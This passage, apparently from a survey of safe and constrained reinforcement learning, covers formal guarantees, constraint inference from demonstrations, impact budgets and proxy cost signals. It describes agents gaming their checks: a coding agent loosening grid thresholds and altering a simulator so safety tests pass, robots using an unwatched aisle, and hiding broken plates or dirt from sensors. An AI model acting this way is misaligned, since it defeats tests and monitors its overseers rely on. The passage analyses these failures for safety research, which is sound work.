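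Less ambitious versions are already plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and computers that provably block logins without the right credentials. They also point out that outsiders can inspect and dispute a written specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept the objection that models of people and societies are poor, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works well for a robot in a hallway, which can assume that a visitor may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and keep enough distance to stop in every case. It works much less well for a system that advises millions of people. Somebody might misuse almost any piece of advice,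 so if the set includes everything people might do, hardly any advice would pass.

A broader version of the objection is that the world is too complex to model at all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Long plans therefore need a very accurate model. With ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over a thousand steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million.

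Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world that someone can model accurately. That seems right, but the system's own model may be a network that nobody can understand, and the proposal needs one that people can trust. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are both accurate and open to formal analysis. This is still a research programme, but the paper cites early results, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure.

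Dalrymple and colleagues' third reply is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit and testable. They recommend watching for signs during operation that the model is wrong and handing over to a simpler backup system if they appear. The backup matters because some systems, such as a moving car, can't safely switch off.

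### Which predicted states are bad

The other main objection is that somebody still has to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' example for household robots requires useful help while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but a verifier can't use that phrase until someone defines harm. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that proxies for it can fail. Learning the specification from data doesn't fully solve this, since many specifications usually fit the same data. Dalrymple and colleagues fairly defend the proposal by noting that most other approaches need a specification too.

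All the methods in this section depend on someone's choice of what counts as bad. The designer of a barrier function chooses h, and the designer of a reachability filter chooses ℓ. LAMBDA receives its costs from the simulator, and Nakamura and colleagues labelled their images by hand. They labelled spilled sweets, so their filter avoids tearing the bag only if the tear would cause a spill. The model then predicts which actions lead to the states marked as bad, including actions that nobody thought of. This helps because people can often recognise a bad outcome without knowing what might cause it.

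Dalrymple and colleagues remark that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. With those facts, the model could predict that the molecule stops cells from dividing, but the prediction wouldn't include the judgement that this is bad in a healthy child and good in a tumour.

The energy limit from the start of this section protects things that nobody listed, because many kinds of damage have the same physical cause. But the designer still chose energy as the thing to limit and 2.5 joules as the threshold, and both choices have drawbacks. The limit stops the robot from hammering in a nail, which takes several joules per blow. It also permits harms that need very little energy, such as leaving the freezer door open. Throwing away a passport takes no more energy than throwing away an old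 leaflet, and the robot can tell which one matters only if it knows something about what people want.

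## Finding conditions that nobody wrote down

A robot that should keep a passport and throw away a leaflet needs information about what people want. In the methods so far, a designer supplied that information by writing a cost function or a formula, or by labelling examples. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, from the reward to the cost functions. Constrained reinforcement learning requires both, and a designer can get the costs wrong too. If she forgets the lamp when she writes the reward, she will probably forget it again when she writes the costs.

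Ray and colleagues accept that the cost functions need a source, but argue that nobody has to write them by hand. Researchers already learn reward functions from human data, such as people's choices between two behaviours, and the same techniques can learn cost functions. They also conjecture that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents will meet those requirements more reliably. Their reason is that learning algorithms usually need less data when they exploit known structure in a problem, and the division into "dos" and "don'ts" may be such a structure. Their experiments don't test this conjecture, because the costs in Safety Gym are all hand-written.

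### What happens to the conditions left out

An example from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* can be extended to show how much it matters if a designer limits some kinds of harm and forgets others. A recommender system affects four things its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

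Suppose that the system starts with a simple chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below 0. The table shows where the system ends up under different limits.

| Limits | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| None | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity at least 5 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
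| Diversity and well-being at least 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Diversity and well-being fixed at 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

Without limits, the two unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum, as the theorem in the paper predicts. A limit on diversity raises its minimum from 0 to 5 and changes nothing else in the theorem. Diversity therefore falls from 7 to 5, while well-being, which the designers forgot, still falls to 0. The designers are still better off than with no limit.

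Adding only some of the missing conditions can even make a system less safe. Suppose the system stops once revenue and engagement have both reached 6, which uses 72 of the 100 units. Diversity and well-being could then both be as high as 3.74. If the designers also require a diversity of 5, only 3 units remain and well-being can be at most 1.73. Similarly, the shield that kept a robot away from the vase sent it towards the lamp.

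These results depend on the attributes competing for the same resources. A robot gains nothing by breaking a lamp that isn't in its way, so such a lamp may be safe even if the reward leaves it out. The model gives more reason to worry about money, attention, land or computing power, because an agent can nearly always put these to some other use.

Losing a forgotten attribute doesn't always leave people worse off overall. In the table, the total rises from 16 to 17.2. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes a related criticism of the paper's second theorem, which says when optimisation does arbitrarily large harm. The theorem requires that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, which might not be true in reality. It also excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible score, although optimising the wrong thing can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how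 bad life can get.

Neth's simpler condition is that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. When this holds, maximising an objective that leaves out the attribute eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Limits on other attributes can't prevent this, because they only rule out some achievable worlds, and any remaining world with that attribute at its minimum is still worse than today's. For example, if no amount of revenue, engagement and diversity could make up for a community having no well-being, the designers have to protect well-being itself.

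### Too many failures to list

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that it is hopeless for the designer of a very capable agent to try to think of all the missing conditions. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. These changes reduce outages but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

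The designer could forbid both tricks once she thought of them. Marklund and colleagues agree that she can usually patch any particular failure, but say there are too many possible failures to identify and exclude in advance. They support this with a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain.

In the simplest version, every possible outcome is either safe or unsafe, and knowing about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Say one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. Describing one safe outcome wouldn't be enough, because she writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. She needs a long list of alternatives. If p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, the objective must contain at least

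(1/p) × D bits

of information about what she wants. D is the KL divergence between a safety rate of one half and a rate of one in a thousand, which is about 4. If p is one in a billion, she has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far worse. For the coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

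Constraints don't seem to avoid the bound. A designer can express a ban on certain outcomes by giving them a very low reward, so the information in the ban counts towards the same total.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that outcomes reveal nothing about one another. A short condition such as "nobody gets hurt" rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good. They argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable together or not at all. But "nobody gets hurt" applies across groups that otherwise have little in common. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against listing bad outcomes one by one than against stating general conditions, provided the agent understands what "hurt" means.

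Marklund and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to limit the agent's capabilities, for example by stopping its training early, which also limits how useful it can be. The other is to let the agent keep learning what people want as it works, from their feedback, their answers to its questions, or its surroundings.

### Learning from what people avoid

People who take a longer route to avoid a danger reveal something about that danger. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon in which an agent can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, but a lion lives on it in the real world and not in the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that only maximises its reward learns to use the lower bridge, and the lion eats the agent. If the agent had watched an expert take the upper bridge, it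 could have concluded that something was wrong with the lower one without knowing what.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It requires a reward for the basic task and some demonstrations, and it assumes that people mostly choose routes with high rewards but sometimes don't. The probability of a route is

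P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route removes it from the sum, which makes every remaining route more probable. The algorithm looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable without ruling any of them out.

Suppose ten people carry boxes across the room with the vase, and each step carries a penalty of 1. They can take four steps straight through the vase, six steps around it, or twelve steps over the balcony. All ten take the six-step route.

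| Forbidden | Chance that one person takes six steps | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9% | 6 in 10 billion |
| The vase's square | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| The balcony | 11.9% | 6 in 10 billion |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the vase's square makes the demonstrations more than a billion times as probable, so the algorithm adds that constraint first, even though nobody mentioned the vase.

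The balcony is harder to judge. Nobody went there, but it was the longest way round, so they had no reason to. The floor might be rotten, or the balcony might be safe but slow. Once the vase's square is forbidden, forbidding the balcony too raises the probability only from 97.6% to 100%, which is hardly any evidence. This is an example of the identification problem. People may avoid an action because it is forbidden or only because it is unrewarding, and the demonstrations can look the same in both cases. A robot with boxes to deliver to the balcony would need to know whether the balcony is safe.

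The last row of the table shows another difficulty, which is that the best-scoring constraint forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. This happens because an extra ban can never make the demonstrations less probable unless it rules one of them out. Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit too little. They also mention limiting the choice to a library of plausible constraints. Earlier researchers built such a library by using reachability theory to compute sets of states that are likely to be unsafe.

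The first test of the algorithm used a nine-by-nine grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The algorithm correctly identified several constraints on places, actions and features of the environment. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and an agent would hardly ever have made that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the data closely, but many of them weren't real.

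In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had learned the basic reward from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but avoiding those made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three empty squares.

All the demonstrations had to be free of violations. If one of the ten people had stepped on the vase, the algorithm could not have forbidden the vase's square. The algorithm's probabilities are exact only if every action has a predictable result. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments with chance events. Its algorithm also estimates how much risk the demonstrators were willing to take, which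 is close to inferring a budget as well as a cost.

### Constraints as neural networks

Checking states and actions one at a time is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any position. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network that estimates, for each state and action, whether it is allowed. Training repeats three steps:

1. An agent learns to maximise the known reward without doing what the network currently marks as forbidden. Anwar and colleagues use the Lagrangian method of Tessler and colleagues for this, with a budget close to zero.
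2. The algorithm compares the agent's runs with the experts' runs.
3. It adjusts the network to mark what the experts did as allowed, and what only the agent did as forbidden.

In the cartoon, the agent first crosses the lower bridge, where no expert goes, and the network learns to mark that bridge as forbidden. The agent then switches to the upper bridge. Once the agent's runs look like the experts', the network has nothing more to learn. An extra term in the training discourages the network from forbidding more than it needs to. The algorithm works from sampled runs, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

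The third step shows a general weakness of learning from demonstrations. If the agent finds a better way to do the task that no expert had thought of, the network can't distinguish it from a forbidden shortcut, because both earn more reward than the experts' behaviour and neither appears in the demonstrations. The method can therefore forbid a good solution only because no expert thought of it.

The limits of people's abilities cause a similar problem. The people in the room can't climb along the ceiling, so their behaviour gives no evidence about whether a climbing robot should be allowed to hang from the lamp. The identification problem is worst where the robot's abilities differ most from those of the people it learned from.

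Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly in *The Specification Trap* that data about behaviour can't settle what ought to be done. Someone may choose one option over another out of moral commitment, on a whim, or because they misunderstood the choice, and the record looks the same in each case. More recordings of the same choice wouldn't reveal the reason. A robot can still learn from demonstrations to avoid the vase without knowing why people do, but the reason matters when circumstances change. If people walked around the vase only because the floor beside it was wet, the robot should stop doing so when the floor is dry.

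### Many tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of other tasks can resolve some of this ambiguity. Suppose ten people must deliver a box to a table near the balcony. The balcony route takes four steps, and the only other route takes six. If they use the balcony, it isn't forbidden. If all ten avoid it, their behaviour is more than a billion times as probable with a ban as without one, as it was for the vase's square. Kim and colleagues (2023) build on this idea by learning a single constraint from demonstrations of many tasks.

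The tasks must vary enough that at least one gives people a good reason to go onto the balcony. If the balcony is a detour on every delivery, we would learn almost nothing about whether it is safe, even from a thousand deliveries. Such a task may be difficult to arrange for serious dangers, because experts and their employers tend to avoid tasks that make a dangerous choice tempting.

Ray and colleagues also have in mind a constraint shared by many tasks when they conjecture that "don'ts" transfer better than rewards. The room with the vase shows why they might be right. Suppose a learner explains the six-step route with a penalty for breaking the vase instead of a ban. The detour adds two steps, so any penalty above 2 explains what perfectly rational people did, and the learner might settle on 3. In a room where the detour adds six steps, a robot with that penalty breaks the vase, while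 a robot that learned a ban still goes around it.

The ban transfers to another room only if the learner described it in the right terms. "Do not enter the third square from the door" explains the demonstrations as well as "do not touch the vase" does, but it is useless in another room. The ban may also be too strict. People who took two extra steps to save the vase might not have taken two hundred, especially while carrying a sick child. Their behaviour in the first room fits a moderate penalty as well as it fits a ban, so the data don't support a learner's assumption that it is a ban.

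Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints work for new agents with different bodies or different rewards. This is encouraging because it shows that a constraint needn't be tied to the agent that learned it, but it doesn't establish that constraints transfer better than rewards. To test that fairly, researchers would need to learn a constraint and a penalty from the same demonstrations, then try each in new tasks, including some where breaking the rule earns much more reward than before and some where people would want an exception.

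### The state people have left the world in

A robot may be able to learn what people avoid without watching anyone, because the state of a house partly reflects what its long-term occupants care about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* uses this idea in a simulated room containing a vase. According to Ray and colleagues, the assumption is that an environment arranged by people contains information about which behaviour they consider safe.

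Suppose the vase is still intact after people have crossed the room 50 times. If they didn't care about it and each crossing had a 10% chance of breaking it, its chance of surviving all 50 would be only 0.5%. If they took care and each crossing had a 0.1% chance of breaking it, its chance of surviving would be 95%. A robot that initially considered both explanations equally likely should therefore be more than 99% sure that people were taking care. It can then add a penalty for breaking the vase.

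An intact vase is stronger evidence that people care about it if it would probably have broken without their care. If the vase arrived this morning and only one person has crossed the room since, its survival is almost no evidence. The same is true of an intact cobweb in a corner that nobody can reach. The robot therefore needs a world model that predicts how the room would have changed if people hadn't been careful, and errors in that model cause errors in the constraint the robot infers. It also needs to know roughly how long people have been in the room.

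This approach suits conditions such as "leave this as it is". The passport, for example, has stayed in the same drawer for years while hundreds of leaflets have gone into the bin. The approach helps less with harms that leave no trace in the room. The robot can't infer from the state of the room that it shouldn't read the owner's letters, because the room looks the same whether or not someone has read them.

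### Asking before causing a side effect

When the state of the house doesn't show which side effects are acceptable, the robot can ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study how an agent should choose questions about possible side effects. Asking about everything isn't practical. If 20 features might or might not matter, the answers have over a million possible combinations. But the robot needs to know only about the features that its most useful plans would change.

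Suppose the robot has three routes through the room. The straight route breaks the vase and has a return of 7.29. A five-step route takes the robot's dirty wheels across a pale carpet and has a return of 6.56. The six-step detour changes nothing and has a return of 5.90. The robot takes the detour until it has permission to take another route. It doesn't have to ask about the lamp, since none of the three routes affects it.

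If the robot may ask only one question, a cautious rule is to choose the one that minimises its largest possible regret, meaning the return it could miss because it didn't ask about something else. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it takes the detour and might miss the 1.39 it would have gained by going through the vase. If it asks about the vase and the answer is no, it can miss at most 0.66, so under this rule it asks about the vase.

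Any owner would find that question strange. The rule doesn't account for how likely each answer is. If there is a 1% chance that the owner would let the robot break the vase and a 50% chance that she would let it cross the carpet, asking about the vase is worth 0.014 on average and asking about the carpet is worth 0.33. A robot with even a rough idea of what people usually want would ask about the carpet.

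A robot can distinguish forbidden actions from unrewarding ones better by asking questions than by watching demonstrations. It can ask whether the balcony is safe, and it can ask about actions that no person could do, such as hanging from the lamp. But it can ask only about effects that its world model represents. If the model doesn't represent scratches, the robot will never ask whether it may scratch the floor, and it will treat a route that scratches the floor as one that changes nothing.

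### A budget for impact

The remaining approach limits how much the agent changes overall, without trying to find out which things matter, in the hope that a small total change can't include much harm. Most proposals subtract a penalty for impact from the reward. In 2017, for example, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a large penalty on the difference between the world with the AI system and the world as it would have been without it. Amodei and colleagues instead suggested an impact budget, which lets the agent pursue its task freely as long as its total impact stays within a limit.

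Either version needs a measure of impact. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts the states that the agent can no longer get back to:

impact = the average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can still get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Moving a chair has no impact because the robot can move it back. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. If each object in the room is either intact or broken, those states are half of the total, so the impact is 0.5. The same calculation covers the lamp, and nobody has to mention either object.

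A budget and a penalty work quite differently with this measure. Suppose a robot has to make a five-egg omelette in a kitchen that also contains the vase. Breaking the first egg removes half the states, breaking the second removes half of the rest, and so on. After five eggs the impact is 31/32. Breaking the vase as well would add only 1/64, so the penalty for the vase would be a thirty-second of the penalty for the first egg. A budget of exactly 31/32 would rule out breaking the vase.

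The impact budget works in this kitchen because the task uses all of it. If the robot could make the omelette with four eggs, it would have enough budget left to break the vase. If it dropped an egg on the floor, it wouldn't have enough left to break a replacement. The designer has to know how much impact the task requires, and working that out takes about as much thought as listing the eggs the robot needs to break.

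The measure also doesn't account for what people value. In a simple model, throwing away the passport and throwing away the leaflet each remove half the states, so they count the same. Ray and colleagues make a similar criticism of defining safety as never entering a state the agent can't leave. Such a rule excludes good irreversible actions, such as many of those in cooking, as well as bad ones.

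The baseline matters too. If the baseline is the state of the kitchen when the robot started, then a person who eats a sandwich uses up some of the robot's budget, and the robot can save budget by taking the sandwich away. Using what would have happened without the robot as the baseline avoids this problem, because the person would have eaten the sandwich anyway. But the robot then needs a good model of what people would have done.

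Attainable utility preservation measures impact through goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. The impact of an action a in state s is

the sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the highest return the agent could still earn on goal i afterwards. If one of the goals is to bring the owner her vase, breaking the vase has a large impact. Increases count as well as decreases, so copying the owner's keys also has an impact, since it makes many goals easier to reach. A designer could limit the total over a run in the same way as any other cost. The passport would count for more than the leaflet if some of the goals required a passport, so the choice of goals brings back part of the problem that the measure was meant to avoid.

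The strictest budget allows no change to anything the objective leaves out. In the model of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, every gain in the agent's objective is then a real gain for people, if the objective correctly values the attributes it includes. This budget can also prevent the agent from achieving anything. In the recommender example, fixing diversity and well-being at 7 left the total at 16, because no resources remained for revenue and engagement.

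Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the agent can do better if people keep changing which attributes it may trade. At each stage, it trades the attribute that adds the least value per unit of resources against the one that would add the most, and everything else stays fixed. In the recommender example, the system could first trade diversity against revenue until both are 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. Doing the same with well-being and engagement would then raise the total to 20, the highest possible. The proof requires that the agent doesn't interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

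Neth objects that this procedure assumes people can measure every attribute and how much each one currently matters. If they could, they would hardly need an incomplete objective. Holding an attribute constant is also difficult if nobody can measure it. He considers a less demanding policy: people let the system optimise the best objective they have, stop it when things seem to be getting worse, and try to write a better one. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving. It might work for a recommender, where users' well-being could decline over months. It would work less well for the passport, because the owner may not notice it is gone until she needs to travel.

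## When the constraint is itself a proxy

An owner who notices that her passport is gone can add a limit on lost documents. The robot will then keep the recorded number of lost documents within the limit, but that protects her next passport only if the record is accurate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as satisfying an objective literally without achieving what its designer intended. An agent can satisfy a limit in the same way.

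### Four places where a proxy can enter

Suppose the owner of a crockery warehouse wants her crate-moving robot never to break anything. She installs a camera that counts broken plates on the floor, and she allows an average of two counted breakages per shift. Her constraint differs from her wish in its cost signal (the camera's count rather than actual breakages), its budget (two rather than zero), its form (an average rather than an absolute limit) and its list of harms (broken plates rather than anything broken).

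The cost signal is the camera's count, which stands in for the damage. A cost function can be crude even when the sensor is accurate. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning, a robot incurs the same cost at every step in which it exceeds a speed limit, however fast it goes. The cost therefore gives a robot that has to speed for a moment no incentive to speed only slightly. The benchmark's cost for exceeding a height limit is more informative because it increases with height.

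The budget is often a number chosen for convenience. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, sets a budget of 25, the same number Safety Gym had used, both for tasks where a robot must avoid hazards and for tasks where it must keep to a speed limit. That is a demanding limit for the speed tasks, where algorithms without constraints ended with costs between about 450 and 960. A shared budget helps researchers compare algorithms, but it is a poor measure of how much harm anyone would accept, unless a step of speeding is just as bad as a step in a hazard.

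The constraint limits an average, although the owner said "never". *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training language models, explicitly makes the same substitution. It replaces the requirement that every response be safe with a limit on the expected cost, because safety is hard to guarantee for every possible response.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a limit on average cost can hide unsafe responses. Suppose any response with a cost above 0 is unsafe, and a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half its responses are unsafe. In one of their experiments, a model met the average limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training under that limit didn't make it any safer. When they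 counted only costs above 0, very safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell.

Such credits are impossible if costs are never negative, but an average can still hide a rare, severe accident, such as the robot pulling down a rack of plates. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes also measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

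Finally, the owner's list contains only plates, so the wine glasses are a missing condition.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A faulty measurement does little harm if its errors are small and unrelated to what the agent does. If the camera misses one broken plate in twenty at random, the count is slightly too low for every plan. Errors that depend on the agent's choices can do much more harm. Suppose the robot has four plans, and the camera covers very little of the unlit back aisle.

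| Plan | Crates moved per shift | Breakages counted | Plates broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, main aisle | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady, main aisle | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast, main aisle | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast, back aisle | 75 | 1 | 6 |

The budget of 2 rules out driving fast in the main aisle. Of the other three plans, driving fast in the back aisle moves the most crates, so it is the best feasible policy. It breaks three times as many plates as the steady plan, and more than the plan the budget rules out. The robot only has to compare crates and counts to choose it, and doesn't need any notion of hiding.

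This is a selection effect. In the main aisle, a faster robot moves more crates and breaks more plates, so a plan with a high reward and a low count of broken plates is suspicious. The robot may have found a better way to work, or the camera may be missing some of the breakage.

The effect can be strong even if errors are rare. Suppose a robot considers 900 careful plans that each move 50 crates and 100 reckless ones that each move 80. All the careful plans are within the owner's limit, and all the reckless ones exceed it. The camera misjudges only two of the reckless plans, so 902 plans appear to be allowed. An inspector who checked these at random would almost never find a bad one, but the robot will use one of the two misjudged plans because they have the highest reward.

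Errors also matter more because the best feasible policy often uses its whole budget. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), agents trained on three Safety Gym tasks earned high rewards while keeping their costs very close to the limit. The paper presents this as a success, and it is one if the costs are measured correctly. But if a camera misses a fifth of all breakages, a robot with a count of exactly 2, the owner's limit, is breaking 2.5 plates per shift. A robot with a count of 1 would be breaking 1.25, which is still within the limit.

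Training can add errors of its own, much as a planner tends to choose routes whose risk its world model underestimates. Many algorithms use a cost critic, a network that estimates the future cost of each action. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But an agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will expect a cost of 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, for an average of 9. With ten such actions, it will expect almost exactly 8. In symbols, for estimates Q(a) + ε whose errors ε average zero,

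E[min over a of (Q(a) + ε)] ≤ min over a of Q(a)

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this bias can build up because the critic learns its estimate for one state partly from its estimates for later ones. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares the critics' estimates in Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID multiplier with average costs over 1,000 episodes, and finds the estimates consistently too low in several environments. As a result, actions that earn a high reward but break the constraint can look safe, and the agent selects them.

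### Whether a penalty does better

A penalty relies on the same camera. If the robot in the warehouse loses w crates' worth of reward for each breakage the camera counts, it drives fast in the main aisle when w is below 1.25, fast in the back aisle when w is between 1.25 and 70, and slowly when w is above 70. No weight leads to the steady plan, although any weight between about 6.7 and 13.3 would if the count were accurate.

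When a sensor misses the same share of harm everywhere, the comparison is closer. In the cluttered room from the section on Lagrangian methods, a robot that bumps the furniture C times per run has a return of 10C − C²/2. With an accurate sensor, a budget of 4 and a penalty weight of 6 both lead to 4 bumps. The table shows what happens if the sensor misses some bumps and nobody adjusts the budget or the weight.

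| Share of bumps recorded | Bumps with a budget of 4 | Bumps with a penalty weight of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 8 | 7 |
| 40% | 10 | 7.6 |

The budget does slightly better if the sensor records more than two thirds of the bumps. The penalty does better below that share, and at 40% the budget has no effect, because an unconstrained robot's 10 bumps are recorded as only 4. The exact figures depend on this robot's return, but the reason for the difference is general. A budget limits the count to a fixed number, however little of the harm that count covers, while a penalty weakens as the sensor gets worse but still reduces the reward for every recorded bump.

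A constant error in the cost estimate favours a fixed penalty over a budget more clearly. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can learn from badly wrong reward estimates if they still rank its actions correctly, whereas a constrained agent has to compare its cost with an absolute threshold. If a critic underestimates every policy's cost by 2, a fixed penalty still ranks the policies the same way, but a budget of 4 admits policies that cost up to 6. Even a small error can matter near the threshold. If the true cost is just over budget and the estimate is just under, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

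Unlike a budget, a fixed penalty also keeps pushing the recorded cost down after it reaches the budgeted level. Suppose two plans move 60 crates each, one with no breakages and one with two. Under a budget of 2, the robot has no reason to prefer either plan, but any penalty for breakages makes it choose the plan with none. This also reduces unrecorded harm when the same carelessness causes the recorded harm too. For example, a robot that drives more gently to protect the plates will probably break fewer glasses.

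The same pressure can encourage hiding. If the robot can push broken plates under a shelf, a penalty for each broken plate counted gives it a reason to hide every one. Under a constraint, a robot already within its budget gains nothing by hiding another. So the penalty's continuing pressure helps if taking care is the easiest way to lower the count, but does harm if hiding plates is easier.

### The cleaning gridworld

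Osei's cleaning robot can also choose between carrying dirt to a bin and hiding it under a rug, where a sensor can't detect it. At the start of a run, 20 of the 25 squares count as clean, four are dirty, and the one with the bin never counts. The sensor's reading can therefore rise from 20 to 24. The true reward is 1 for each patch of dirt that reaches the bin. The table shows how each patch affects the three totals.

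| What happens to the patch | Rise in the reading | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot covers it with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and still holds it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the rise in the reading equals the true reward plus the cost. Each patch belongs to exactly one row, and the robot can carry only one patch at a time, so the same holds for the whole run:

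proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" is the total rise in the reading. Osei proves this identity for every policy in this grid. The cost therefore measures the gap between the sensor and the real objective exactly.

It does so because Osei designed the grid and listed both ways to exploit the sensor. Rearranging the identity gives true = proxy − cost. Leaving discounting aside, a designer who subtracts this cost from the proxy at a weight of 1 is training on the true reward. A designer who can write such a cost function can therefore already calculate the true reward.

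A single unlisted exploit breaks the identity. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, where the sensor would miss it. Each patch pushed there would raise the reading by 1 without incurring a penalty or earning any true reward. If this were quicker than using the bin, the best policy would be to push all the dirt under the cupboard, and the penalty on rugs would make this more attractive by removing the easiest alternative. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on the structure of this environment and may not hold elsewhere.

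Osei trained one agent on the sensor's reading alone and another with a penalty of 2 for each unit of cost.

| | Sensor only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final reading | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered (of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Reported cost | 2 | 1 |
| Reported rise in the reading | 2 | 3 |

Anyone who looked only at the sensor would rate the two agents equal, although one disposed of half the dirt and the other disposed of none.

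Some of the details are inconsistent. The agent with the penalty covered nothing, so its cost of 1 can only come from a patch it was still holding at the end, yet Osei describes its policy as free of both exploits. For the other agent, a final reading of 23 is a rise of 3, not 2. If it was also holding a patch at the end, its cost should be 3. The identity holds either way because it follows from the rules of the grid, but exactly what the first agent did is unclear.

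Osei attributes the remaining dirt to the robot moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. The training set-up may also have contributed. The network's input includes the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the time, so nothing in the input shows when the last step is coming. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives fourteen steps after a pick-up is discounted to 0.98, slightly less than the 1 point the robot gained by picking up the dirt. Training may therefore have favoured holding on to a patch.

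The experiment tests a penalty, not a constraint in the sense of the earlier sections. It has no budget, and the weight of 2 never changes. Osei does show what a hard budget would achieve. If no run may have a cost above K, the identity gives

true ≥ proxy − K

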